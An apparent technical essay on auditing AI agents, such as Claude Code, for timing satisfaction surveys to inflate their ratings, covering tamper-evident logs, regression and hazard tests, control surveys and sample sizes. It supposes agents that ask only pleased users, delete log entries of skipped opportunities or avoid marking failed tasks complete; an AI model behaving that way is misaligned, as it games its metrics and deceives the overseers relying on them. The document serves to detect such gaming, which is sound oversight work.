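Neither policy takes satisfaction into account. But an auditor who counts turns would find that the session-based policy asks three times as often when things go well, while one who counts sessions would find that the turn-based policy strongly favours difficult sessions.

Counting completed tasks is riskier, because the unhappiest users may give up before the task is done. Suppose users complete their task in 800 of 1,000 sessions, and the agent shows a survey in 40 of those and in none of the other 200. The trigger rate per completed task is then 5%, and it leaves out the abandoned sessions. If the agent also decides when a task is complete, it can keep a failing session out of the count by never marking the task complete.

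Logging every turn is safest, because an auditor can group turns into sessions later but can't recover individual turns from a session entry. Session entries would also miss an agent that asks for feedback in an unbiased 5% sample of sessions but always waits until the user says thank you. For the main test, the auditor should use the declared rule's unit, or report results for both turns and sessions if the rule doesn't specify one.

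A turn should start with something the agent doesn't control, such as a message from the user. In Anthropic's optional tracing feature for Claude Code, each user prompt opens a new record, and the model requests and tool runs that follow are grouped under it. But Claude Code can also start turns on its own, and its event log counts those as prompts too. A trigger log should mark such turns as ineligible if nobody was there to see a survey.

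### Who should keep the log?

The audited system should not be able to write to its own log. Many agents can edit files and run commands, and an agent that could change its log could delete the records of survey opportunities it passed over. The system shouldn't be able to read the log either, because it might learn which sessions are due for a control survey.

The software should record the situation, the propensity and the decision before the survey appears. If it records them only after the rating arrives, it can leave out sessions that turned out badly. Prompt reporting closed a similar loophole for stock option grants. The software can later add the display and the response as separate entries with the same opportunity number, so nobody has to edit the original. Similarly, for surveys with several questions, PostHog already sends one event per answer under a shared submission number.

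To detect later changes, the software can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different string. Each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

If someone changes entry 20419 from "eligible" to "not eligible", the entry's hash no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 20420, so they would have to recompute every later hash in the log as well.

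An operator who holds the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. If the software sends the latest hash to the auditor at fixed times, such as once an hour, the auditor can detect any later change to the entries up to that point, including a deletion. Changes to newer entries will leave no sign if they are made before the software sends the next hash, which is a reason to send it often.

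The chain can't reveal opportunities that nobody logged. To look for them, the auditor can compare the number of entries with a count kept for another purpose, such as the number of requests the operator paid its model provider for. Gaps in the numbering also help, but for this the trigger log needs a single count that never restarts. Claude Code numbers its events, but the count restarts with each new process, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice.

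### When the outside record-keeper has something to sell

Giving the log to an outside company doesn't guarantee an honest record. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied what happened when China's central government took air pollution monitors away from city governments. City leaders' careers depended partly on air quality, and some cities had been spraying water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016 the government began handing nearly 1,500 monitoring stations to six private companies. It assigned each company to cities in several provinces and paid the running costs itself, so the companies wouldn't depend on the cities.

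The cities could still buy other things from the companies, such as equipment and services for their own local monitoring. Fisman and colleagues studied city-company pairs that signed at least one such contract between 2015 and 2018. Before the reform, the chance of a contract in any quarter was 12.5%. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the company that ran the city's monitors than for the other five.

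Stations reported about 6% less fine-particle pollution after their city signed a contract with its own monitor, according to Fisman and colleagues. Satellite estimates for the area around those stations showed no change.

Officials might give more business to a company that already works in their city because they know it, which could explain the contracts but not why reported pollution fell while the satellite estimates stayed level. The researchers also compared these cities with others that bought at the same time from one of the six companies that wasn't their own monitor. Reported pollution still fell in the cities that had bought from their monitor. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was young enough to be promoted, as you would expect if careers were the motive.

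The evidence for a bargain is indirect. Satellite estimates are much less precise than ground readings, and nobody observed a city and a company agreeing to lower the numbers. The researchers doubt that the companies altered the data directly, because the stations ran automatically. They suspect more water spraying instead. A hash chain would not protect against that, because the station would accurately record air that someone had cleaned.

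A company that keeps a trigger log could face the same temptation if it also sells the operator cloud storage or analytics. The operator could agree to buy nothing else from that company, although Fisman and colleagues note that such a rule might put off bidders. Either way, the auditor should check the log against something the record-keeper doesn't control, as the researchers did with satellites.

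### Keeping the evidence without keeping the conversations

A detailed log conflicts with privacy. According to Anthropic's data policy, Claude Code's rating prompt stores only the rating, with no transcript or other session data. This protects users, but an auditor who received only the ratings would know nothing else about the sessions.

The optional request to share a transcript can appear only after a rating prompt, so it can't provide transcripts from unsurveyed sessions, and surveyed users can decline it. Anthropic keeps shared transcripts for up to six months. It keeps ordinary session data for 30 days for most commercial customers and for consumers who don't allow training on their data, and for five years for consumers who do. An auditor who arrived three months late, even with full access, would find older sessions mainly from people who had agreed to training, and they may not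 be typical users.

One partial remedy is to compute the features the auditor needs and then delete the text. The log might keep the number of turns and errors, whether the user repeated a request, and a predicted satisfaction score from a fixed model. Claude Code's event log does something similar by default, recording the length of a prompt while hiding its contents. But someone has to choose the features in advance, and if the agent responded to a sign of frustration that nobody thought to record, the auditor can't go back and look for it. If the policy is a language model that reads the conversation, the auditor also can't replay its decisions without the text.

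The other remedy is to keep full transcripts for a small random sample and let the auditor read them under supervision. Surveys are rare, so sampling all sessions at the same rate would capture few surveyed ones. In the product with 10,000 sessions, a 1% sample would contain about five. The operator could instead keep half of the 480 surveyed sessions and one in 40 of the 9,520 others, for a total of 478 transcripts. The auditor can correct for the different rates by counting each sampled surveyed session twice and each of the others 40 times. Someone other than the operator should select the sample. If users have to give permission, it is better to ask before the session, so that the outcome doesn't affect who agrees.

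Some customers don't allow any retention, which may leave only the calculated features. An organisation that uses Claude Code can also collect the evidence itself, since Anthropic lets it send survey ratings and other session events to its own data collector. The conversations then don't have to leave the organisation. But one organisation may have too few ratings for a useful test. At the built-in rate of one eligible session in 200, 10,000 eligible sessions would produce only about 50 surveys.

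## Does the system ask more often when it expects a good rating?

Once a log covers every decision opportunity, an auditor can check whether the trigger rate rises with predicted satisfaction, much as Mu and colleagues checked air monitors against pollution alerts. The auditor has no such alerts, so they usually have to predict satisfaction first.

### The test in three steps

The auditor first estimates predicted satisfaction, S, for every opportunity, whether or not a survey followed. The estimate can use only what happened before the system decided whether to ask.

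The next step is a logistic regression, which models how the chance of a survey depends on S and on the conditions in the declared rule, D:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βS + γD

Here p is the probability of a survey and p / (1 − p) is the odds. D might include the channel or the time since the user's last survey. The coefficient β is how much the log odds rise when predicted satisfaction goes up by one unit and D stays the same.

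Finally, the auditor tests whether β is zero. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z value, which falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time if the true β is zero. A clearly positive β means that the system asks more often in sessions with high predicted satisfaction than the declared rule explains.

If the declared rule gives an exact probability π, such as Kapa's 4% for eligible users, the auditor can build it into the model:

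log(p / (1 − p)) = log(π / (1 − π)) + α + βS

Now α and β should both be zero. If α is nonzero and β is zero, the system asks more or less often than the operator declared, but without regard to satisfaction.

Under a fixed rule, every departure is a breach, so the auditor does not need a regression to find one. A regression can still show whether missing surveys are more common where S is low.

An auditor who trusts the logged propensities can compare them instead of the decisions, which takes far fewer log entries. The decisions are much noisier because most sessions get no survey, whatever rating the system expects. But they are harder to fake, since software could record the declared propensity while using a different one.

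### What happens when the predictor is often wrong

No auditor knows who was really satisfied. Suppose that the predictor is right 75% of the time for satisfied users and 75% of the time for unsatisfied ones. In the example, it sorts the sessions like this:

| | Sessions | Really satisfied | Surveys | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfied | 6,000 | 5,250 | 330 | 5.5% |
| Predicted unsatisfied | 4,000 | 1,750 | 150 | 3.75% |

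The true gap in trigger rates between satisfied and unsatisfied users is 4 points (6% against 2%), but the auditor measures only 1.75 points because each group contains both kinds of user. In the first group, 87.5% of users are actually satisfied, and in the second, 43.75% are. The groups differ by 43.75 points in satisfaction instead of 100, so the auditor measures 43.75% of the true gap.

The standard error of the gap is about 0.42 points, which gives a z of about 4.2. The logistic regression gives a z of 4.0 because it calculates the standard error slightly differently. If the system followed the declared rule, a z that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 audits.

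A short formula shows how much the quality of the predictor matters:

z ≈ √N × ρ × r

N is the number of sessions, ρ is the correlation between being surveyed and being satisfied, and r is the correlation between the prediction and real satisfaction. In the example, ρ is 0.086 and r is 0.47, so z is about 100 × 0.086 × 0.47, or 4.0. To have an 80% chance of passing 1.96, an auditor needs an expected z of about 2.8, which takes roughly 4,900 sessions, or four times as many if r is half as large.

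Multiplying ρ by r assumes that the predictor's errors are unrelated to triggering, so that among equally satisfied users, the system is no more likely to survey those the predictor overrates.

If the system follows the declared rule, this assumption holds automatically, because the trigger depends only on D. A poor predictor can therefore hide strategic timing, but it can't make a system that follows the rule fail the test more than 5% of the time. The assumption matters once a system has failed. Suppose a bug stops the software from surveying people on phones, who type shorter messages, and the predictor treats short messages as a sign of dissatisfaction. The auditor would correctly find a breach of the declared rule but would mistake the bug for strategic timing.

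The predictor and the system can also have the same errors. If both predict higher ratings from polite users than those users actually give, and the system surveys polite users more often, the timing is still strategic because it follows the rating the system predicts. But the auditor will overestimate how much the timing inflates the score.

### Where the predictions come from

An auditor can train a model on users' ratings, ask a large language model (LLM) to read the transcript, or try to recover the system's own estimate.

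Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, took the first approach with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands asks for a star rating every time the agent finishes a piece of work, so the agent doesn't choose when to ask. Using 1,747 rated sessions, the researchers trained models to predict the rating from 15 features, such as the user's mood and whether the agent had pushed code to a shared repository. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.29 with the users' ratings. LLMs given the full record of each session did worse (0.14 to 0.23) and tended to give lower ratings than the users did.

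LLMs can do much better on customer-service chats. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted ratings from transcripts, and its predictions correlated at about 0.65 with the customers' own ratings. But only 537 of 8,880 sessions ended with a rating, and people who choose to give one may have stronger feelings, which would make their ratings easier to predict.

Ratings are hard to predict partly because people use rating scales differently. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested predictions of the ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 assistant replies while planning trips, recipes and similar things. Predictions from LLM judges given no information about the user had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with the actual ratings. An LLM given a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36. Simply reusing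 the score the same person gave in the most similar earlier situation reached 0.33, so most of the improvement seems to come from information about the person.

The table shows how many sessions an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting the policy in the example. The numbers are rough because most of these correlations are for ratings from 1 to 5, not for a split into satisfied and unsatisfied.

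| Predictor | Correlation with users' ratings | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on customer-service chats | 0.65 | 2,500 |
| The invented 75% predictor | 0.47 | 4,900 |
| LLM with the user's past ratings | 0.36 | 8,200 |
| Model trained on coding sessions | 0.29 | 13,000 |
| LLMs on coding sessions | 0.14–0.23 | 20,000–54,000 |
| LLM judges without user history | 0.13–0.21 | 24,000–63,000 |

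A busy product can supply even the largest of these numbers within days. A small customer's account may never do so.

Some predictors may be useless. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 21 people who tried a research assistant that tailored its reports to them. The participants found 73% of its output satisfactory. LLM judges predicting these verdicts never did better than always guessing the more common one.

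Unhappy users, who matter most here, are hard to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 824 messages from ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to identify the messages sent right after those replies. Their scores combine how many of these messages they found with how often the messages they flagged were correct. Random guessing scores 17.8%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best detectors scored about 33%.

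### Impressive scores that answer a different question

Predictors look far better when researchers compare them with outside readers instead of users. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had a panel of three people rate simulated customer-service conversations. Two LLM judges' ratings had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with the panel's. This is good evidence that LLMs can imitate an outside reader's ratings, but an auditor needs to know how the user would have rated the conversation.

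An auditor also cannot safely use task success as a substitute for satisfaction, though it is often easier to check. Bodhwani and colleagues found that the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all conversations in the sample. Real customers have more at stake than a panel, so their ratings may follow success more closely, but among OpenHands users the correlation between ratings and pushing code was only 0.12.

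Accuracy figures can mislead too. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 detected signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, in users' messages with 91.7% accuracy. But it found only about 73% of the real signs, and about 73% of those it reported were real. These figures imply that roughly 15% of cases contained a sign, so a program that never reported one would have been right about 85% of the time.

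The ideal predictor would be the system's own estimate of the rating, since strategic timing depends on the rating the system expects, even when that expectation is wrong. If the trigger policy is a trained model that outputs a satisfaction score, the operator can log that score. With a language model, the auditor would have to look for the estimate in the model's internals.

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a method that might help. It adds a positive and a negative prompt to the end of a conversation, takes the difference between the model's two resulting internal states, and uses a small regression to turn that difference into a score from 1 to 5. With about 700 labelled sessions, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings from experts, not from the users themselves. An auditor with access to the audited model could try this. But a model can contain information about satisfaction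 that its trigger policy never uses, and the added prompts may produce an estimate that played no part in the original decision to ask for a rating.

### Training on ratings the system selected

The obvious training data is the set of ratings the product already has. If the system chose when to collect them, the auditor is building the test from a sample selected by the system under audit.

This does little harm if the choice depends on satisfaction alone. In the example, the system is three times as likely to survey a satisfied user, so a model trained on the ratings will triple the odds that any given user is satisfied:

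P(satisfied | features, rated) / P(unsatisfied | features, rated) = 3 × P(satisfied | features) / P(unsatisfied | features)

A user with a 50% chance of being satisfied gets a prediction of 75%. Every prediction is too high, but users are still ranked in the same order, and the test for β requires little more than that ranking.

Real systems react to features of the conversation, which can be much worse. For example, a system might never survey users who have repeated a request unless they later turn out to be satisfied, while surveying 5% of everyone else.

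| | Sessions | Really satisfied | Surveys | Good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User repeated a request | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 6,600 (82.5%) | 400 | 330 (82.5%) |

The system has raised its score from 70% to 83%, but a model trained on these 420 ratings would learn that repeating a request is a sign of satisfaction. The auditor would then find a trigger rate of 1% in the sessions with the highest predicted satisfaction and 5% in the others, and might wrongly conclude that the system deliberately surveys unhappy people more often.

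Weighting each rating by one over its propensity can correct for some selection, much as *USM* corrected for users' unequal willingness to answer. It can't help here, because the 1,600 unhappy users who repeated a request had no chance of a survey and so left no ratings to weight.

Chen and colleagues combine ratings with predictions for unrated sessions and correct for the predictor's average error. Their correction works only if rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution, which a survey audit can't assume. Even in OpenHands, where the agent doesn't choose when to ask for a rating, rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages, though most other differences were small.

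Ratings from randomly timed surveys are therefore the safest training data. An LLM that has never seen the product's ratings also avoids the circularity, but the auditor still needs some such ratings to measure the LLM's accuracy.

### Choosing the moment within a session

An agent that can ask for a rating at any turn can choose sessions at random and still time its requests for when the user seems pleased. Suppose it chooses 500 of 10,000 sessions at random, and each session has eight turns, one of which is a turn where the user sounds pleased. If the agent also chose the turn at random, about 63 of the 500 surveys would fall on pleased turns, but if it waited for those turns, all 500 would. A regression with one row per session would not detect this timing.

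The auditor can use a hazard model instead. The hazard is the probability that the agent asks at turn t, given that it hasn't asked yet:

log(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + βS_t + γD_t

Each turn has its own row, and a session drops out after its survey if the rule allows only one per session. S_t is predicted satisfaction at turn t. The baseline α_t can vary by turn, so an agent that usually asks late in a session won't fail the test just because satisfaction tends to rise by then. In the example, the hazard is 5% at the pleased turns and zero at all others.

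Satisfaction is hard to predict at a single moment because the best clue is often the user's next message. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier labeled chatbot replies as satisfying or unsatisfying to the user. Given only the conversation up to that reply, it averaged about 75% accuracy across the two classes, the same as the invented predictor above. Given the user's next message as well, it averaged about 95%. The auditor can't use that message if the survey appeared first, since the user may be reacting to the survey.

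Earlier messages are safe to use, and a change in tone can be informative. One of the detectors that Saito and colleagues tested flags unusual messages. It scored 20% when given only the latest message and about 33% when also given the previous one. One user asked for an Instagram bio and followed up with the single word "SHORTER", which means little without the request.

### P-values from simulated surveys

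The ordinary p-value assumes that the trigger decisions are independent once the model accounts for S and D, which is true if the software makes a separate random draw each time. If the rule instead surveys everyone during a few randomly chosen hours, the decisions are not independent, and an outage during one of those hours can produce a strong correlation by chance.

Environmental statisticians have the same problem with pollution monitors, because neighbouring places have similar air. They call it preferential sampling when the choice of where to measure depends on the level of what is being measured. Watson (2020), in *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling*, ran simulations with no preferential sampling in which pollution varied very smoothly from place to place. Ordinary correlation tests that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so more than 40% of the time.

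Watson solves this by simulating the choice of locations. The researcher uses the readings to estimate pollution everywhere, then measures how tightly the monitors cluster around each one by its average distance to its nearest neighbours. A rank correlation between the two shows whether monitors cluster where pollution is high. The researcher then fits a model of monitor placement that ignores pollution, draws many artificial networks from it, and calculates the same correlation for each. The p-value is the share of artificial networks with a correlation at least as extreme as the real one.

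A second version of the test covers a fixed list of places that researchers either sampled or didn't. It uses a logistic regression on known conditions and the estimated pollution to model whether they sampled each place, as the survey test does with D and S.

A survey auditor has an advantage, because the declared rule says how the system should choose and there is no need to estimate it. For a rule like Kapa's, the procedure would be:

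1. Keep every real opportunity in its real order, with its predicted satisfaction.
2. Go through the log and draw surveys at random with a probability of 4%, starting a new 30-day gap for each user who gets one.
3. Fit the regression to the simulated log and record β.
4. Repeat this M times and count the simulated values that are at least as extreme as the real one. Call that number b.

The p-value is then (b + 1) / (M + 1). A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 simulations, but Watson recommends running as many as possible, because with so few the result depends heavily on luck.

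The simulated logs reproduce the rule's side effects, including ones an auditor might forget to model, such as the lower trigger rate per question that Kapa's gap produces for heavy users. These side effects therefore won't make the real log look suspicious.

The method needs a declared rule that is precise enough to simulate, along with the history of any changes to it.

Watson's test assumes that pollution varies smoothly over the distances between monitors. An auditor who predicts satisfaction for each session from its own transcript doesn't need a similar assumption. Both the test and the basic survey regression also assume that the preference runs in one direction, so the regression could miss a system that surveys delighted and furious users but avoids everyone in between. Comparing trigger rates across five or ten bands of predicted satisfaction would reveal that pattern.

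The test catches real preferential sampling more often when it has more data. In simulations where pollution varied over very short distances and the preference was strong, it succeeded 21% of the time with 50 monitors, 65% with 100 and every time with 250. With a weaker preference and 50 monitors, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. A "pass" from a small log is therefore very weak evidence that the system isn't choosing when to ask based on the rating it expects. Watson also points out that the p-value doesn't measure how far the sampling has distorted the average.

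### Users who come back

Similarity between one user's sessions matters if the software randomly picks users rather than sessions, for example by surveying a random 5% of people after every session. A few loyal, cheerful customers in that 5% could then make random selection look like strategic timing. The similarity doesn't matter if the software makes a separate random draw for each session.

The usual correction multiplies the variance of β by

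1 + (m − 1) × c_S × c_R

where m is the number of sessions per user, c_S is the correlation between predicted satisfaction in two sessions by the same user, and c_R is the same for being surveyed. With ten sessions per user, a c_S of 0.4 and a c_R of 1, the variance is 4.6 times as large. The standard error roughly doubles, and the z of 4.2 falls to just under 2.

In a simulation, the auditor only has to make the random draws the same way the rule does, so if the rule picks users, the draws should be by user. Watson did not have this option and left a similar problem open, because a monitoring network keeps most of its sites from one year to the next. Repeat users may be rare in some products. Only 12.75% of the OpenHands users who gave ratings did so in more than one session.

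### Testing many groups

Auditors will want to know whether a system behaves differently by language, customer or model version. If they test 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64% even when the system does not time its requests strategically. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which the pollution researchers used on their monitors, controls for this.

Splitting the data also makes real effects harder to detect. Dividing the 10,000 sessions into 20 equal groups reduces the expected z from 4.0 to about 0.9 in each group, which gives each group only about a one in seven chance of passing 1.96. It is better to run a single test on the whole log first and look at groups afterwards, unless there is reason to suspect that the system surveys happy users more often in one group and unhappy users more often in another, since the two effects could cancel out.

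The auditor can use simulated logs to test many groups at once. For each simulated log, the auditor records the largest z in any group, and then checks whether the largest z in the real log is unusually large compared with those values.

Trying several methods creates the same problem as trying several groups. Watson applied the monitor test to moss samples that researchers had collected in Galicia, Spain, to measure lead. The p-value was 0.01 when the test used only each sample's nearest neighbour, but 0.09 when it used the nearest eight. An auditor who can choose among five predictors of satisfaction has similar freedom, and should pick one before looking at the triggers.

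### Adjusting for too much

Adding every available variable to the regression to rule out other explanations can hide strategic timing.

Suppose the system in the example sets its survey rate by whether a user says thank you. It surveys 11% of users who do and 1% of those who don't. Half of the satisfied users say thank you, and so do a tenth of the unsatisfied ones.

| | Sessions | Trigger rate, satisfied | Trigger rate, unsatisfied |
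|---|---|---|---|
| User said thanks | 3,800 | 11% | 11% |
| User didn't say thanks | 6,200 | 1% | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 6% | 2% |

Adjusting for thanks hides the strategic timing the auditor is looking for, because the system uses thanks to identify satisfied users. After the adjustment, there is no difference between satisfied and unsatisfied users in either row, so β is zero.

Controlling for variables that the system ignores can still weaken the test if they are strongly correlated with predicted satisfaction. If these variables together explain 90% of the variation in S, the standard error of β is about three times as large, and a z of 4.0 falls to about 1.3. Watson also found that the monitor test lost much of its power when other conditions strongly influenced the monitors' locations.

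The main test should therefore adjust only for the conditions in the declared rule. If the declared rule is to ask after a thank-you, thanks belongs in D and the system passes. In a similar case, *Preferential monitoring site location in the Southern California Air Quality Basin* (Jones, Zidek and Watson, 2023) found biased siting of air-quality monitors around Los Angeles, but the agency in charge acknowledges that the bias is intentional.

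After a system fails the test, adding variables can show how it chooses when to ask. Watson used the test this way on British monitors that measured black smoke, a form of soot, in 1966. The monitors clustered in polluted places, perhaps because both pollution and monitors were more common where more people lived. Adjusting for population density made almost no difference to the p-values, so density alone couldn't explain the clustering. A survey auditor could similarly add variables for thanks, errors and repeated requests, one at a time. If β falls to zero when thanks is added, thanks is probably the system's cue or closely correlated with it.

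## Do the ratings it chose to collect differ from ratings collected at random?

The regression in the previous section relies on predictions of each user's satisfaction, and most predictors are poor. Control surveys, which are sent at random moments, avoid this problem because users rate the session themselves. If the system's survey timing doesn't depend on satisfaction, its own surveys and the control surveys should get about the same ratings.

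### How the comparison works

Software outside the audited system makes a random draw at every eligible decision opportunity. If the draw selects that opportunity, the user gets a survey regardless of what the system decided. This control survey matches the system's own in form, wording, scale and position on the screen. The system must not have access to the result of the draw beforehand, because it could then take more care in those sessions.

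In the product with 10,000 sessions, 87.5% of the ratings the system collects are good, compared with about 70% of those that control surveys would collect. If everyone answers, the timing inflates the score by 17.5 points. The regression could only show that the timing depends on satisfaction.

To test for strategic timing, the auditor should compare only survey opportunities that are eligible under the declared rule. Suppose the operator declares that surveys appear only in sessions of at least five turns, and unhappy users tend to give up sooner. Control surveys sampled at random from all sessions would then get lower ratings than the system's own surveys, even though the system follows its rule. A random sample of all sessions is still useful because it shows how far the system's score is from the satisfaction of all users. If the log marks which opportunities were eligible, the auditor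 can use one sample for both comparisons.

The auditor should compare whole distributions as well as averages. In this invented example, the system surveys 5% of opportunities and both averages are 3.6 stars:

| Rating | Control surveys | System's surveys | Implied trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 stars | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 stars | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| 4 stars | 30% | 44% | 7.3% |
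| 5 stars | 30% | 14% | 2.3% |

This system avoids both furious and delighted users, which a comparison of averages would miss. The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

trigger rate at rating k = overall trigger rate × (share of k in the system's ratings / share of k in the control ratings)

In the running example, this gives 6% (4.8% × 87.5/70) for satisfied users and 2% (4.8% × 12.5/30) for the others. These are the system's real trigger rates, and the auditor found them without predicting anything.

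A chi-squared test compares the whole distribution of ratings in the two groups. For each rating in each group, it squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the two groups had the same distribution, divides the result by the expected count, and adds up these values. With five possible ratings, the sum exceeds 9.49 only about 5% of the time if the distributions are the same. A comparison of averages is more sensitive when the system simply favours happy users, so it is the better main test.

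### Recording what the system would have done

The auditor can learn more by recording whether the system chose to ask for a rating at each control survey. If an agent asks for ratings by calling a survey tool, the software lets it finish its turn and records whether it called the tool. If that turn was randomly selected for a control survey, the software cancels any such call and shows the standard form.

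Suppose the draw forces 2,000 surveys in the running example. They reach about 1,400 satisfied users and 600 others. The system would have surveyed 6% of the satisfied users (84 people) and 2% of the others (12 people).

| System's recorded decision | Control surveys | Satisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have asked | 96 | 84 | 87.5% |
| Would not have asked | 1,904 | 1,316 | 69.1% |
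| All | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |

If all 2,000 people answer, the difference between the first two rows has a z of about 3.8, far more than chance would normally produce.

In the plain comparison, the two sets of ratings are collected differently. The agent might introduce its own surveys with "I'm so glad I could help!", or most of them might date from before an outage. Either could produce a gap even if the system chose when to send surveys at random. In the recorded-decision design, all 2,000 people get the same form from the same draw over the same period, so neither can explain why the 96 are happier.

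The two designs together can also separate the effect of timing from the effect of how the system asks. Suppose 95% of ratings from the system's own surveys were good, compared with 87.5% from control surveys at moments when the system would have asked and 70% from all control surveys. Timing would then account for 17.5 points of the 25-point gap, and the other 7.5 would come from how the system asks.

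When an agent decides to ask, it may already have written a warm message to go with the survey, and cancelling the tool call doesn't remove that message. The software should hold the message until the draw and remove any request for feedback from it. Otherwise the "would have asked" group gets a friendlier survey than the rest.

### How many answers it takes

For two groups of equal size with true satisfaction rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of answers needed in each group is

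n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Real difference | Answers per group | Surveys per group at a 10% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% against 70% | 82 | 820 |
| 75% against 70% | 1,250 | 12,500 |

Detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 15 times as many answers as detecting one of 17.5 points. At a trigger rate of 4.8%, a system needs about 260,000 sessions to trigger 12,500 surveys itself. But most operators will already have plenty of ratings from the system, which reduces the number of control answers they need. With an unlimited supply of the system's ratings, 54 control answers would be enough to detect the 17.5-point gap, and about 660 would be enough for the 5-point gap.

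The recorded-decision design needs more control surveys, because the system itself would have chosen to send only about one in 21 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the policy in the running example, an auditor needs about 1,070 answers, which takes about 10,700 control surveys at a 10% response rate.

The auditor can reduce that number by making the draw after the system's decision and drawing more often where the system has decided to ask. With groups of equal size, 75 answers in each are enough. For example, the software could force a survey at half of the moments the system picks and at 2.5% of the others. About 31,000 sessions would then produce roughly 750 control surveys in each group, and a 10% response rate would yield the 75 answers. To estimate overall satisfaction from these surveys, the auditor has to weight the two groups by their real shares.

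When nearly everyone gives top marks, a system that chooses whom to ask can't raise its ratings much above those collected at random. *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness* (Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that a videoconferencing system showed after randomly selected workplace meetings. When asked how effective the meeting had been, 82% of respondents gave five stars and 12% gave four. If four stars counts as good, 94% of these ratings were good, and a system that avoided every unhappy user could raise that share by only about 6 percentage points.

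The researchers also polled 2,000 employees of their own organisation by email. Half rated with stars, and the other half chose from mostly positive labels, ranging from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective". Answers were much more spread out with the labels. Entropy, a measure of spread with a maximum of 2.32 bits for five options, was 1.44 with stars and 2.07 with labels. An operator planning an audit could first change the scale for both kinds of survey.

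### Other reasons for a gap

Ratings that users volunteer are a poor substitute for control surveys. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) analysed 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Customers prompted by email gave an average of 4.3 stars, and those who came to the website on their own gave 3.88. The prompted reviews had a larger share of four- and five-star ratings, a far smaller share of one- and two-star ratings, and about the same share of three-star ratings.

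The retailers did not assign customers to the two groups at random. The website showed earlier reviews to people writing there, while the page linked from the email did not. This may have influenced the ratings, since those written on the website fell as a product collected more reviews, while those prompted by email stayed level. But the email requests seem to have reached different people. When retailers introduced them, the average rating rose from 3.8 to 4.1, while ratings from unprompted customers hardly changed.

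An auditor who compared an AI system's survey scores with feedback from its thumbs-down button could therefore find a gap of 0.4 stars even if the system did not time its surveys strategically. The fair comparison is between two sets of prompted ratings. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse, 2017), the published version of the study, proposes emailing a random sample of buyers, which would work much like a control survey.

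The prompts also have to be equally prominent. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) cites earlier research in which requests drew in customers with moderate experiences and made ratings less extreme. If the control survey is more prominent than the system's own, it may collect more three- and four-star ratings for that reason alone.

*When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, by Jung, Ryu and colleagues, summarises two randomised experiments with over 300,000 customers of South Korean online marketplaces. In the first, customers of a travel site got reminders to write a review one, five, nine or 13 days after their trip. For each delay, the researchers compared customers who got a reminder with a randomly assigned group who didn't. Reminders sent too early made people less likely to write a review, but the timing had a negligible effect on the ratings themselves. This result bears on an argument an operator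 might make, that its system gets better ratings because it asks at a more convenient time.

Convenience is therefore a weak explanation for a large gap. The evidence is indirect, though, because a trip is over by the time any reminder arrives, while an AI system can ask for a rating before the user finds out whether its answer works. The experiments also varied the delay regardless of how the trip had gone, so they did not test a system that waits for a good outcome before asking.

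Timing can still change ratings a little by changing who answers. In *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews*, Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that weekend reviews averaged 0.04 stars lower across almost 400 million reviews on 33 platforms, apparently mainly because different people write at weekends. The effect also appeared in reviews that companies had requested, including in tests that randomly assigned requests to weekdays or weekends. Control surveys should therefore run on the same days as the system's own, but a preference for weekdays could explain only a very small gap between the two sets of ratings.

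Having been surveyed recently also affects a person's ratings. Hosseinkashi and colleagues ran a two-week experiment with 4,600 users. Three groups had survey trigger rates of 1%, 5% and 15% with no minimum gap between surveys, and a fourth had a 15% rate with a minimum gap of seven days. The group with the seven-day gap gave the fewest perfect ratings, and frequent surveys without a gap skewed ratings further towards the top. In a separate analysis, they compared people who had seen a similar number of surveys. The share giving five stars to both questions fell by 1.6% once seven days had passed since the last survey.

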